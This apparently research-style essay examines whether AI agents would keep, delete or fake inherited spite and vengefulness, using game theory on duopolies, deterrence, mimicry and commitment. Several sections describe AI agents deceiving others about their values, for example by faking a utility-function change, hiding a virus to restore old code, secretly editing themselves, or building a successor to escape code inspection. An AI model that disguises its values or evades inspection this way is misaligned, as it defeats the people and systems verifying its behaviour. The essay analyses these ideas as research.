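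$$q_1 = \frac{12 - (1 + \tau_1)\,q_2}{2}$$

and the same formula applies to firm 2 with the numbers swapped. Solving the two equations together gives these results:

| Weights | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| −1/3 and 0 | 4.8 and 3.6 | 3.6 | 17.28 and 12.96 |
| −1/3 and −1/3 | 4.5 and 4.5 | 3 | 13.5 and 13.5 |
| −1 and 0 | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 |
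| −1 and −1 | 6 and 6 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

If neither firm is spiteful, either one can raise its profit from 16 to 17.28 by adopting a weight of −1/3 on its rival's profit. If its rival has already done so, adopting the same weight raises its profit from 12.96 to 13.5. Each firm gains by becoming spiteful whether or not its rival does, but when both do it, both earn less than before. Customers benefit because the price falls from 4 to 3.

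Heifetz and colleagues explain the gain by separating two effects of a preference. The direct effect comes from the change in the agent's own behaviour, and the indirect effect comes from how others respond. If firm 1 raised its output from 4 to 4.8 and its rival didn't react, firm 1 would earn 15.36, a direct loss of 0.64. But the rival cuts its output to 3.6, which raises the price by 0.4 on all 4.8 of firm 1's units, an indirect gain of 1.92.

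When spite is slight, the direct loss is especially small compared with the indirect gain. If firm 1 produces $d$ units more than 4, the direct loss is $d^2$ and the indirect gain is $d(4+d)/2$. With $d = 0.1$, the firm loses 0.01 and gains 0.205. Heifetz and colleagues found in a companion paper that some departure from maximising one's own payoff is beneficial in almost every game, though not necessarily a departure towards spite.

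Firm 1 can't get the same benefit just by announcing that it will produce 4.8 units. If its rival believed the announcement and produced 3.6, a Firm 1 that cared only about profit would earn more, 17.64, by cutting back to 4.2 units. The rival would expect this and wouldn't reduce its own output so much. Spite removes the temptation to cut back, though a firm with another way to commit to 4.8 units might not need it.

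The best weight depends on the rival's. Against a rival with a weight of 0, firm 1 earns most with a weight of −1, which brings in 18. Against a rival with a weight of −1, firm 1 earns most with no spite, making 9 compared with 8 at a weight of −1/3. If both choose −1, neither earns anything. If both choose −1/3, neither can earn more by changing its own weight alone.

Helmut Bester and Werner Güth's *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, an early study of this type of game, allowed agents to be altruistic or selfish but not spiteful. Selfishness was stable when each agent's activity hurt the other. Later work by Friedel Bolle and Alex Possajennikov allowed agents to put negative weight on each other's payoffs and found that spite was stable in these cases. Possajennikov's *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* finds that spite is stable for a large set of parameters, but that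 only selfish preferences are stable when agents can't tell what others want.

A preference can be stable once everybody has it without evolution ever leading there. Heifetz and colleagues dealt with this by studying how a population changes over time. In their model, each agent's payoff is $(\alpha - b x_j - x_i)x_i$, where $x_i$ is its own activity, $x_j$ is its rival's, $\alpha$ is a positive constant and $b$ measures how much the rival's activity hurts it. They prove that for values of $b$ between 0 and 2/5, a population that starts with every weight from −1 to 1 converges on

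$$\tau = -\frac{b}{2+b}$$

In the range the proof covers, the surviving spite is always weaker than 1/6. The formula gives −1/3 for two firms with identical products ($b = 1$), but the proof doesn't cover that case.

Whether spite pays depends mainly on whether the other side yields or pushes back when pushed. When one firm produces more, its rival does best to produce less, so aggression pays, and spite makes a firm aggressive. Macé and colleagues therefore suggest keeping environments like this, including games like Chicken, out of AI training. In an arms race, however, new missiles on one side usually lead the other side to build more. A spiteful country would build too many, provoke its rival into responding, and end up less secure than before. Some goodwill towards the rival would serve it better.

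Spite can benefit an agent even when each agent's efforts help the others. Cheikbossian and Peña (2026) studied this situation in *Evolutionary branching of social preferences in a public good provision game*. If one member's work can easily replace another's, a malevolent member can do less and leave the others to make up part of the difference. If the members' efforts depend strongly on one another, slacking makes everyone else's work less useful, and benevolence evolves instead. Larger groups favour preferences closer to selfishness.

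Cheikbossian and Peña also found that there may be no single best level of spite or goodwill. When efforts are very easy to substitute, a population whose members all have the same preference can split into coexisting types with different preferences. An agent in such a population couldn't work out how spiteful to be without knowing which types it would meet.

None of these results shows that spite is good for a group. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* reports that when equilibria are stable, making everyone more altruistic never lowers the group's payoff. Making everyone more spiteful therefore can't raise it, even where each member has a reason to become more spiteful.

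### What an already spiteful agent would keep

If a program inherits vengefulness from a human brain, that vengefulness will be directed at wrongdoers, which is roughly what deterrence requires. In the duopoly it would usually have no effect, since neither firm has wronged the other. General spite raises profits in the duopoly, but it is rare in people and would invite attacks in the deterrence game. So the deterrence game gives an agent a reason to keep a typical human taste for revenge, as long as the taste isn't set off too easily. The duopoly and the $100 game favour a hostile preference only if it has the right strength, which depends on the rival.

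An agent that cares only about profit would adjust its spite accordingly, and would delete it when facing a rival with a weight of −1. An agent that *inherited* spite would judge the choice differently, because the old utility function in Miller and colleagues' first condition already includes the wish for harm. Suppose firm 1 inherited a weight of −1/3, so that it scores every outcome as its own profit minus a third of its rival's:

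| Rival's weight | Profit if firm 1 keeps its spite | Profit if it deletes it | Own score if it keeps it | Own score if it deletes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.28 | 16 | 12.96 | 10.67 |
| −1/3 | 13.5 | 12.96 | 9 | 7.2 |
| −1 | 8 | 9 | 4 | 3 |

In the last row, spite loses the firm money, but the firm would still keep its spite because its rival loses much more. Inherited spite can therefore persist in situations where an agent without spite would never adopt it. Against a rival with a weight of 0, the firm would want to become more spiteful, since a weight of −1 would score 15 by its present standards.

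The same applies in the deterrence game. If a vengeful agent values each unit of harm to an attacker at 0.5, retaliating gives it 4 units of satisfaction, so by its own standards it loses 9 units in a mistaken attack instead of 13. If deleting its taste for revenge meant that its rival always attacked, it would lose 10 units every time. It would therefore keep the taste however often mistakes happened, whereas an agent that didn't value revenge would refuse to adopt it if $e$ were above 0.77.

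Two spiteful firms would still have a reason to give up their spite together. If each puts a weight of −1/3 on the other's profit, both score 9 by their own standards. If both deleted their spite, each would score 10.67 by those original standards, because the rise in its own profit would outweigh its dislike of the other's gain. If only one deleted its spite, that firm would score 7.2 and the other 12.96 by the same standards, so each would want to see the other's new utility function before giving up its own spite.

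## Does the advantage survive when values can be hidden or faked?

In the deterrence game, a taste for revenge protected the agent because its rival could see the taste. Observability is the degree to which other agents can tell what an agent's values really are. With no observability, the rival knows what share of agents would take revenge but can't tell whether it is facing one of them.

Let $p$ be the share of avengers. The rival gains 4 units by attacking and loses 8 if the agent retaliates, so its average gain from attacking is $4 - 8p$. The rival attacks if fewer than half of the agents are avengers. If more than half are, it leaves everyone alone, including agents that would not retaliate.

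Imitators that never retaliate do slightly better than the avengers who protect them. If one encounter in ten still leads to a mistaken attack, an avenger loses 1.3 units on average, while an imitator loses 1.0.

Suppose agents leave offspring in proportion to 20 minus their average loss, and the population starts with four avengers to every imitator. Avengers leave 18.7 offspring for every 19 that imitators leave, and after 88 generations they are no longer a majority. Rivals then attack everybody. Avengers lose 13 units and imitators lose 10, so avengers leave 7 offspring for every 10 that imitators leave. Within another 13 generations, fewer than one agent in a hundred is an avenger, and imitators lose 10 units in every encounter instead of the 1 they lost at the start.

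Becoming more ferocious wouldn't help the avengers, because rivals can't see that either.

### Preferences that nobody can see

The economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved more general results in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), using indirect evolutionary game theory. They studied a large population whose members meet at random to play a symmetric two-player game. If nobody can observe anyone else's preferences, every stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs, meaning that neither player could get a higher payoff by changing only its own strategy. Every strict equilibrium, where any such change would lower that player's payoff, is stable.

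The deterrence game becomes symmetric if chance decides which player gets the opportunity to attack. If some attacks happen by mistake, an agent always gets more by not retaliating, so the only equilibrium is to attack and never retaliate, and it is strict. Without mistakes, an agent that nobody attacks loses nothing by being ready to retaliate, so peace is also an equilibrium. It isn't strict, however, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is stable.

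Dekel and colleagues also found that when preferences are perfectly observable, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would give a higher payoff if everybody used it. For outcomes in which players don't randomise, their conclusions mostly hold when preferences are almost perfectly observable or almost unobservable. The exception is that an inefficient strict equilibrium may stop being stable if there is even a tiny probability of seeing another player's preferences. Universal attack is an equilibrium of this type, so avengers may not need to be very visible to have a chance.

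*On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* also reports that when nobody can observe preferences, caring only about one's own material payoff is globally stable in a large set of environments. But *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018), a survey of the field, concludes that evolution favours pure material self-interest only if preferences are hidden and the population is large and well mixed, so that agents with a rare new preference almost never meet each other.

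Programs might not meet at random, since one program can run as thousands of copies that deal mainly with one another. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) found that a mixture of selfishness and morality is stable when agents can't see each other's preferences and like tends to meet like. Morality here means doing what would lead to the best payoffs if everyone else did the same. An agent with this preference might punish attackers without wanting them to suffer, because everybody loses less when everybody punishes.

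### The threshold and the butterflies

The imitators in the deterrence game are an example of what *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups* (Friedman and Singh, 2003) calls the mimicry problem. The paper also describes a threshold problem, where a little vengefulness can make an agent worse off without deterring anybody.

They use a game in which one player decides whether to trust another. If she doesn't, both get 0. If she does and he cooperates, both get 1. If he betrays her, he gets 2 and she gets −1, but she can then punish him, giving up $c$ units for each unit of harm. A player with vengefulness $v$ gets extra utility of $v \ln h$ from doing $h$ units of harm to a traitor. She therefore chooses $h$ to maximise

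$$-1 - ch + v \ln h$$

and the best choice is $h = v/c$, which uses up exactly $v$ units. Betrayal leaves the traitor with $2 - v/c$. That is less than the 1 he would get by cooperating only if $v$ is greater than $c$.

Let $c$ be 0.5. A player with a $v$ of 0.3 gives up 0.3 units after each betrayal and does 0.6 units of harm. The traitor still ends up with 1.4, so he will betray her again. A $v$ of 0.6 would leave him with only 0.8 and deter him. But if evolution has to raise $v$ from zero in small steps, every step below 0.5 makes the player worse off.

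A program that can edit itself doesn't have this problem, since it can raise its $v$ from 0 to 0.6 all at once. A program that inherits human vengefulness may already be above the threshold.

Friedman and Singh illustrate mimicry with butterflies. Monarchs taste horrible because they feed on toxic milkweed, and birds avoid them because of their striking markings. An unrelated species, the Viceroy, has evolved almost identical markings without having to eat toxic plants. The more Viceroys there are, the more worthwhile it is for a hungry bird to try a butterfly with these markings and spit it out if it tastes bad. If Monarchs can survive being spat out, both species can persist.

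This wouldn't help the avengers in the deterrence game. The bird's test kills the Viceroy and spares the Monarch, whereas an avenger has already lost 10 units by the time it retaliates, and then loses 3 more. If hitting back halved the damage from the attack, the avenger would lose only 8 units and do better than an imitator. But then an agent with no taste for revenge would also hit back, to save 2 units.

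### Reputation in small groups

Friedman and Singh argue that life in small groups can solve both problems. Members of a group deal with each other repeatedly, so a player has some reason to cooperate even with someone who isn't vengeful. Let $\delta$ measure how much weight he gives to future dealings, from 0 to 1. He will cooperate if

$$\delta > \frac{c - v}{2c - v}$$

With $c$ at 0.5, he needs a $\delta$ above 0.5 to cooperate with someone who has no vengefulness, but only above about 0.29 if her $v$ is 0.3. So a taste for revenge too weak to deter strangers can still get some members of her own group to cooperate, and this may more than make up for what she loses by punishing. She can also lose little by punishing within a group, because she can tell everyone else about the cheat and let them avoid him.

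Mimicry is difficult in a group whose members know each other well. Outsiders don't know them individually, but may know which group someone belongs to and how vengeful its members tend to be. This tempts each member to let outsiders go unpunished and rely on the reputation the others maintain.

Friedman and Singh suggest that groups control this temptation through status. Suppose the group expects its members to have a vengefulness of $v_n$, and a member whose actual vengefulness is $v$ loses status worth $(v_n - v)^2/2t$, where $t$ is the group's tolerance. Being one unit milder saves him one unit when he has to punish. He becomes milder until losing any more status would outweigh the saving, which happens at

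$$v = v_n - t$$

With a tolerance of 1, a group that preaches a vengefulness of 3 will get 2, so it has to demand more revenge than it needs.

The group also has to stop outsiders from posing as members. Friedman and Singh mention secret handshakes, dress codes, and tattoos too painful for anyone who isn't tough. Copies of a single program could also share a reputation, and they would start out more alike than the members of any human group. But a copy that can edit itself could secretly become less vengeful than the others and still look like one of them.

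### When rivals get a glimpse

Avengers may be able to survive in a large population if strangers can see their type imperfectly. Suppose every agent in the deterrence game looks either fierce or mild, and that these looks are misleading one time in ten. The rival normally holds back, but it attacks a mild-looking agent with probability $q$. With mistaken attacks at 10%, the average losses are:

- $13(0.1 + 0.09q)$ for an avenger
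- $10(0.1 + 0.81q)$ for an agent without the taste

These are equal when $q$ is about 0.043, so the rival only has to act on a mild appearance about one time in 23 to cancel the advantage of not being an avenger.

The rival will attack some mild-looking agents and spare others only if it expects to do equally well either way, which requires half of the mild-looking agents to be avengers. This happens when 90% of all agents are avengers, because mild-looking avengers and mild-looking mild agents then each make up 9% of the population. Avengers and mild agents each lose about 1.35 units per encounter, far less than the 10 that everyone loses without deterrence. If mild agents became more common, rivals would attack mild-looking agents more often, and mild agents would suffer most.

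Friedman and Singh (2009), in *Equilibrium vengeance*, reached a similar result for the trust game, but they also let the strength of the taste evolve. Their players make two types of error. With probability $e$, a player does the opposite of what he intended, like someone who means to cooperate but oversleeps. With probability $a$, he misjudges whether the other player is vengeful. Friedman and Singh assume that stronger vengefulness is easier to see:

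$$a = 0.5\,\exp(-kv^2)$$

where a higher $k$ means sharper perception. A player with no vengefulness is as likely to be misjudged as a coin is to land heads, since there is nothing to tell the types apart, while an extremely vengeful player is almost unmistakable.

In the short run, the shares of the two types are fixed. Friedman and Singh work through an example with $c = 0.5$, $e = 0.05$, $a = 0.1$ and, for the vengeful type, $v = 2$. If vengeful players are rare, strangers may cooperate only with people who look vengeful. Vengeful players then average 0.418 per encounter and the others −0.036, so vengefulness spreads. If more than 75% of players are vengeful, strangers cooperate with everyone. Vengeful players then average 0.760 and the others 0.855, so vengefulness declines.

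For a long-run equilibrium, Friedman and Singh require every surviving type to do equally well, and no other level of vengefulness to do better. A more vengeful player deters more people, because her vengefulness is easier to see, but gives up more whenever someone betrays her. Only two equilibria meet these requirements:

- Nobody is vengeful. Strangers would betray anyone who trusted them, so people avoid dealing with each other.
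- Vengeful and unvengeful players both survive. Both types normally trust strangers, and strangers usually cooperate, though they sometimes betray people who look unvengeful.

The first equilibrium always exists in their model. They prove that the second exists, and is the only one in which players gain from trust, if $c$ is between 0 and 1, $k$ is between 0 and 0.6, and $e$ is below a limit that depends on $k$. This limit is about 0.23 when $k$ is 0.5 and about 0.13 when $k$ is 0.1.

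For example, if $c$ and $k$ are 0.5 and $e$ is 0.05, their formulas imply that about 71% of players are vengeful at the second equilibrium, with a $v$ of about 1.4. Strangers misjudge them 19% of the time, and act on their impressions in only about 8% of encounters. Both types get an average payoff of about 0.75, compared with slightly less than 0 when nobody is vengeful.

Sharper perception makes the surviving avengers milder. When the sharpness of perception, $k$, is 0.1, their vengefulness, $v$, is about 4.5, and strangers misjudge them only 7% of the time. Raising $k$ to 0.5 lowers $v$ so much that strangers misjudge them more often, despite their sharper perception.

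In the model, a few new avengers wouldn't necessarily restore deterrence in a population that has already lost them. Friedman and Singh don't settle whether the better equilibrium is stable, although in their simulations populations that started near it returned to it on average. More importantly, they assume that how vengeful someone looks depends on how vengeful she is. They acknowledge that a player with a $v$ of 0 who could convincingly look vengeful would do better than the real avengers, and that this problem is unsolved for large, unstructured populations.

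### Agents that can edit themselves

A self-modifying agent chooses by its current values, not by material payoffs, and this changes which agents are tempted to become imitators.

An agent that already values each unit of harm to an attacker at 0.5 loses only 9 units, by its own standards, in a mistaken attack. At a mistake rate of 10%, it expects to lose 0.9 units per encounter if it keeps its vengefulness, and 1.0 if it secretly deletes it while rivals continue to fear it. Even a perfect disguise therefore gives it no reason to change. Faking vengefulness would instead tempt an agent that wants the deterrent but has no wish for revenge.

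Miller and colleagues think such an agent would do best to convince others that it had changed its utility function without changing it. If it couldn't do that, it could make a real change and arrange to undo it. For example, it might add a revenge term, let its rivals inspect the term, and hide a virus near its code to restore the old function later.

The virus would have to act against the agent's will, because the agent now judges its options by the revenge term. If that term gives harm a weight of 0.5 and a rival attacks, the agent scores −9 by retaliating and −10 by deleting the term and doing nothing. Its earlier self would have needed the virus because it would have preferred to save the 3 units that retaliating costs.

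A self-editing agent's vengefulness deters attackers only if the agent wants the attacker harmed, and not just relief from its own anger. Suppose an attack leaves the agent with anger that lowers its utility by 5 until it either retaliates or deletes the anger. Retaliating lowers its utility by 3 and deleting the anger lowers it by almost nothing, so the agent deletes the anger and the attacker goes unpunished. A rival that knows this has no reason to fear retaliation. The same anger in a person could still deter attackers, because people can't switch it off.

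An agent's past behavior is also less informative if the agent can edit its own values. If a person has taken revenge on every attacker for thirty years, her next attacker can reasonably expect the same, but a program with an identical record might have removed its vengefulness last night.

Miller and colleagues add that self-editing weakens the incentive to protect a reputation. An agent that breaks a promise normally loses trust it will need later. But an agent that can visibly rewrite itself could break the promise, install a more trustworthy utility function, and ask for trust again. It therefore loses less by breaking promises, and others have less reason to believe them. The same would apply to threats. An agent could save 3 units by not retaliating against one attacker, planning to install a visible taste for revenge before it met the next.

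Even the agent might doubt that its change of values was sincere. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that remembers changing its utility function sincerely, but realises that its past self could have planted both a virus and a false memory. It spends considerable resources searching for the virus, which makes the original change less worthwhile. An agent that has been vengeful from the start has less reason to worry, since no earlier self adopted its vengefulness as a trick. It may still have trouble convincing others of this.

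### Would reading the code settle it?

Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could prove what it values by showing others its code. If it didn't want to reveal everything, a community of AIs could agree to let a program examine each member's code and report only that member's utility function.

An agent might want to keep facts other than its values private. Imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, but if it doesn't know which it is facing, it will only raid the fields. Suppose the AI loses 20 units if the castle falls and 4 if the fields are raided. If the AI can't lie, it will announce when the castle is strong, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak, and the AI loses 10 units on average. If everyone knows the AI can lie, the attacker learns nothing from what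 it says, and the AI loses only 4. Revealing all of its code to prove that it would avenge an attack could therefore do the AI more harm than good, if the code also showed how easy it was to attack.

An inspection that revealed only the taste for revenge wouldn't have to be very accurate to discourage fakes. In the deterrence game, a sincere avenger loses 1.3 units on average. A fake loses 1.0 if undetected and 10 if exposed, because rivals then attack. Faking beats sincerity only if the chance of exposure is below one in thirty.

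False alarms raise the share of fakes the inspector must expose. If the inspector wrongly reports one in ten sincere avengers as fakes, rivals will attack those avengers, and each will lose 13 units. The average loss across all sincere avengers is then about 2.5 units, and the inspector has to expose more than 16% of fakes to make sincerity the better choice.

Even 16% may be hard to achieve against a clever program. After finding a revenge term, the inspector also has to establish that the code it is reading controls the agent and that no virus nearby will change that code. The agent might also have built a successor without the term and be about to hand everything over to it. If the agent is a neural network, there may be no revenge term to find, since its goals aren't written on any one line and the inspector would have to infer them from billions of numbers.

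Computer scientists have proved that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever do a particular thing. But an agent that wants others to believe its threats can make itself easier to check. Miller and colleagues expect many AIs to converge on utility functions that others can readily verify from their code. If rivals attack everyone they aren't sure about, an avenger would have a strong reason to cooperate with inspectors. Proving its vengefulness would cut its average loss from 13 units to 1.3, so it could give up as much as 11.7 units to do this without ending up worse off.

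Rivals that can't read an agent's code may still learn something about its values from its behaviour. Miller and colleagues note that an AI could mislead others about its values by acting against its own interests, but at some loss to itself. They think such deception would be especially hard for an AI spread over several light-years, because it would have to coordinate many distant copies of its code.

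An act of revenge is weak evidence that an agent enjoys revenge. Retaliating once uses 3 units, while an agent that looks like an easy target can expect to lose 9 more units in its next encounter than one that rivals fear. So even an agent that gets no satisfaction from revenge has a good reason to retaliate if its next rival is watching.

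## Could an agent delete the taste for revenge and still deter attacks?

An agent that gets no satisfaction from revenge can still recognize that threats deter attacks. Suppose a program has deleted its inherited vengefulness and meets a rival that would gain 4 units by attacking it. The program can calculate that the rival will stay away if it expects to lose more than 4 units in return, and it can adopt a rule of making attackers lose that much. This is re-derived retaliation, which the agent adopts because it is useful. Macé and colleagues think AI systems should punish to deter bad behaviour and not because they want to harm the offender, though they note that it may be difficult to decide which punishments are appropriate for deterrence.

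If the threat of retaliation fails to prevent an attack in the deterrence game, the agent loses 10 units and must give up 3 more to retaliate. An agent that considers only future consequences won't retaliate, so its rival attacks. A vengeful agent will, because it wants the attacker to suffer.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka invented a puzzle with the same structure, and *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991) compares it with a nuclear threat. Someone offers you a million dollars if you intend tonight to drink a poison tomorrow that will make you sick for a while. You get the money for the intention, whether or not you drink. You know tonight that you will have no reason to drink the poison tomorrow, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to. A deterrent threat also works through the intention to retaliate, which the agent would prefer never to carry out.

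### Handing over the decision

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, considers a nuclear power that can prevent a devastating attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. It knows that retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and that it would have conclusive moral reasons not to do so. Kavka argues that forming the intention is right, because it will very probably prevent the attack without hurting anyone, but that acting on it would be wrong. A rational and morally good agent can't form this intention, because it can't intend to do something it knows it would have conclusive reasons not to do, but a vengeful agent can, because it wants to punish terrible wrongs whatever the harm to others.

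A well-meaning agent could give control of the punishment to a person known to want to punish the offence, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. A program that had deleted its vengefulness could employ another program that had kept it, but then the vengefulness would survive in the second program. An automatic system would work without any desire to make people suffer, but nobody could reason with it after a false alarm. A program clever enough to build such a system might also be able to switch it off, so it would have to convince its rivals that it couldn't.

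Kavka adds that an agent could make its future self willing to retaliate by putting itself through something like a re-education programme. He calls this self-corruption and argues that it could be morally right. By the same reasoning, an agent that is already partly corrupt could do wrong by reforming itself. If a program inherited a taste for revenge that was preventing a catastrophe, it might therefore have a moral reason to keep the taste. But Kavka's argument applies only when enormous harm is at stake and a bluff would probably fail. If the program could commit itself to retaliating in some other way, it could give up the taste and still prevent the catastrophe.

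Sometimes the agent doesn't need to bind itself. In *Devil's Bargains*, the philosopher David Lewis points out that the paradox disappears if retaliation would serve a real purpose when the time came, and that an agent can arrange this by staking its reputation on the threat. It then retaliates against one attacker to discourage the next. This doesn't help against an attack that nobody else will hear about, or against the last rival the agent will meet. If everyone knows which rival is last, retaliating against the one before it also protects nothing, so both can attack safely, and the same reasoning extends back to the first. Reputation works better when nobody knows which encounter will be the last.

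### Why threats are harder to keep than promises

The philosopher David Gauthier had defended nuclear deterrence as rational but withdrew the defence in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). He now thought that carrying out a commitment was rational only if doing so left the agent better off than if it had made no commitment at all.

Promises often pass this test. Suppose a farmer promises to help with her neighbour's harvest if he helps with hers first. After he has helped, she would do even better by breaking her promise, but she can keep it and still be better off than if she had harvested alone.

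Threats normally fail the test. Gauthier imagines two farms on the same lane. One farmer threatens to let the shared part fall apart if her neighbour at the far end stops helping to maintain it. He stops anyway, because he knows she needs it and will look after it herself. If she carries out her threat, she will have no usable lane, which is worse for her than maintaining it alone, as she would have done if she had never made the threat. If she is rational and knows this, she can't sincerely make it.

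Her position changes if the threat is part of a general policy. Gauthier's example is a firm that always retaliates when competitors cut their prices. It may lose money in one price war and still be better off than it would be without the policy. The same can be true in the deterrence game. Suppose an agent will meet ten rivals, one of which will attack by mistake. It would lose 10 units to each rival, or 100 in total, without a policy of retaliating, but only 13 with one. Even while it is retaliating, the agent can see that the policy has left it better off.

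Gauthier excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would bring disaster on the agent itself if they failed. Suppose a threat would prevent an otherwise certain loss of 10 units and would fail only one time in a thousand, but carrying it out would use up 5,000 units. The average loss is then about 5 units, so the threat looks worthwhile in advance. But if it fails, the agent would lose far more by carrying it out than the 200 units it could have saved by threatening twenty rivals. On Gauthier's view, it would then have no reason to carry out the threat, so it couldn't sincerely make it.

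MacIntosh describes an objection that the philosopher Mark Vorobej made to Gauthier's earlier view. The best disposition to have is retaliatory before an attack but forgiving afterwards, so an agent that wants the best disposition available should switch as soon as the attack has happened. People might find this difficult, but a program that can edit itself could delete its policy of retaliating before acting on it. Gauthier's test compares keeping the policy with never having had it, but such a program could also drop the policy after benefiting from its protection.

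### Bombs and coconuts

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) rejects the assumption that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it must be rational to act on it. He imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One becomes disposed to carry out his threats, and regularly threatens to explode a bomb to enslave the other. She protects herself by becoming disposed to ignore threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut.

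Her disposition may have saved her life in the past, but if she acts on it now they will both die. Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so she will soon be free if she hands over the coconut. He thinks refusing would plainly be irrational. The same reasoning applies to someone disposed to carry out threats. It may have been rational to become that sort of person, but that doesn't make it rational to retaliate when doing so is pointless and suicidal.

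Parfit accepts that being irrational can benefit a person. In an example he takes from Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily mad, and the robber sees that threats are now useless. While the drug lasts, the man acts irrationally, burning his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, but it was still rational for him to take the drug.

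This is a good objection to Gauthier's account of rationality, but it doesn't show that a capable program would fail to retaliate. Parfit says people might need drugs or hypnosis to become disposed to do something they think is irrational. A program that can rewrite its decision rules has a simpler method. It could install a retaliatory rule it judged worth having, then remove its own ability to delete the rule for the next ten years. If a rival attacked in the third year, the program might agree with Parfit that retaliating was irrational and still do it.

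### Does the rule become a new taste?

MacIntosh considers the idea that a retaliatory disposition is just a mechanism that controls the agent's behaviour regardless of what the agent wants at the time, like a doomsday machine in its head. But he doubts that the agent would then be *choosing* to retaliate, any more than a country chooses to when its automatic system launches the missiles.

His preferred solution is to change what the agent wants. He thinks it is rational for an agent to acquire new preferences if having them would better satisfy its present ones. An agent that wants as little harm as possible might therefore come to prefer retaliating against attackers. After an attack, it would retaliate because it wanted to, and it would not be tempted to stop.

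If MacIntosh is right, an agent that deletes its vengefulness may have to adopt something like it again, but the new preference doesn't have to be for harm. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that visibly gives itself a strong dislike of breaking its word. If it announces that any attacker will lose 5 units, and breaking its word would be worse for it than carrying out the threat, it will take 5 units from an attacker and stop. It values keeping its word as an end in itself, but it would be just as happy keeping a promise to share its harvest.

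An agent that dislikes breaking its word can deter attacks without malice, but it may not be merciful. If it made a cruel threat because it had misjudged a rival, it would still have a reason to carry it out.

### Choosing before the attack

An agent that follows updateless decision theory doesn't need a special preference for keeping its word. It acts on the policy that looked best beforehand, even after learning that the policy will turn out badly in this case. Before it meets any rivals in the deterrence game, it calculates that it will lose 10 units in every encounter if it never retaliates, and 1.3 on average if it does. It therefore adopts a policy of retaliating, and when an attack comes, it follows that policy without recalculating.

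Unlike Gauthier's agent, an updateless agent might carry out an apocalyptic threat. If a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000 units looked better in advance than a certain loss of 10, it would accept the larger loss when it came. Parfit would presumably call this irrational. Defenders could reply that such agents do better on average than agents that reconsider. Both claims can be true, and a rival deciding whether to attack only needs to know what the agent will do.

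An agent that isn't updateless may have a reason to become updateless before anyone attacks it. Kokotajlo (2019) says in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents have strong incentives to make this change as soon as possible, and that it is like making a great many commitments at once. But a real agent can't work out in advance everything its policy should take into account. It has to decide how long to think before it commits, and it may later discover that it didn't think long enough. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless himself and is now glad that he couldn't actually commit to anything at the time.

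Macé and colleagues suggest that developers might in principle want to train AI systems to have updateless policies for punishment, but warn that this may be difficult in practice, especially when developers have little influence over how their systems behave. The training would have to produce an agent that retaliates after an attack even when this does no good, but never wants to do harm for its own sake.

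### Programs that read each other

A program can also make its behaviour depend on another program's code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, by DiGiovanni (2026), mentions an AI that commits to cooperating if and only if the other AI has made the same commitment. (CLR is the Center on Long-Term Risk.) If one AI removes its commitment to avoid cooperating, the other reads the altered code and doesn't cooperate either.

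Moshe Tennenholtz studied games between such programs in 2004. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) lists his work among several folk theorems. According to these theorems, commitments can support any feasible outcome as an equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee for itself.

In the deterrence game, the agent could hand over its actions to a program that retaliates if anyone attacks. The rival reads the program and stays away. The threat is credible because the agent no longer decides what to do after an attack, as long as nobody can replace the program before it runs.

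But there is also an equilibrium without deterrence. The rival could submit a program that attacks regardless of what the agent's code contains. If the agent reads that program before submitting its own, it does best to submit one that never retaliates, because it then loses 10 units instead of 13. So although reading code lets an agent make a credible threat, it can also let an attacker show that threats will have no effect. Gauthier similarly suggests that the rational response to someone who makes threats may be a policy of resisting them.

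### Taste and policy in the deterrence game

Suppose the agent can bind itself, and can therefore choose between a real taste for revenge and a retaliatory policy. In the original game, it gives up 3 units to take 8 from the attacker, or 0.375 for each unit of harm. If this rate stays the same for smaller punishments, a policy of taking 5 units is enough to outweigh the rival's gain of 4, and it uses up only 1.875. An agent whose taste for revenge is strong enough to make it retaliate values every unit of harm at more than 0.375, so it will take all 8. With mistaken attacks in one encounter out of ten, the results are:

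| | Taste for revenge | Retaliatory policy |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to each attacker | 8 | 5 |
| Agent's loss from retaliating once | 3 | 1.875 |
| Agent's average loss per encounter | 1.30 | 1.19 |
| Average harm to the rival per encounter | 0.8 | 0.5 |

If the agent knows what its rivals would gain by attacking, the policy is slightly better for the agent and considerably better for the rival. But a rival that would gain 6 units would ignore a punishment of 5, and the agent would lose 11.875 units every time it met one. If more than about one rival in 95 were like this, the agent would do better to threaten a punishment of 8 units, and its policy would do as much harm as the taste. An agent that knew little about its rivals might threaten an even larger punishment to be safe.

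A policy of retaliation can also be harsher than a taste for revenge when attackers are hard to catch. If the agent can identify only one attacker in ten, it has to take more than 40 units from that one to make attacking unprofitable on average. An agent that wanted only equal revenge would take just the 10 units it had lost.

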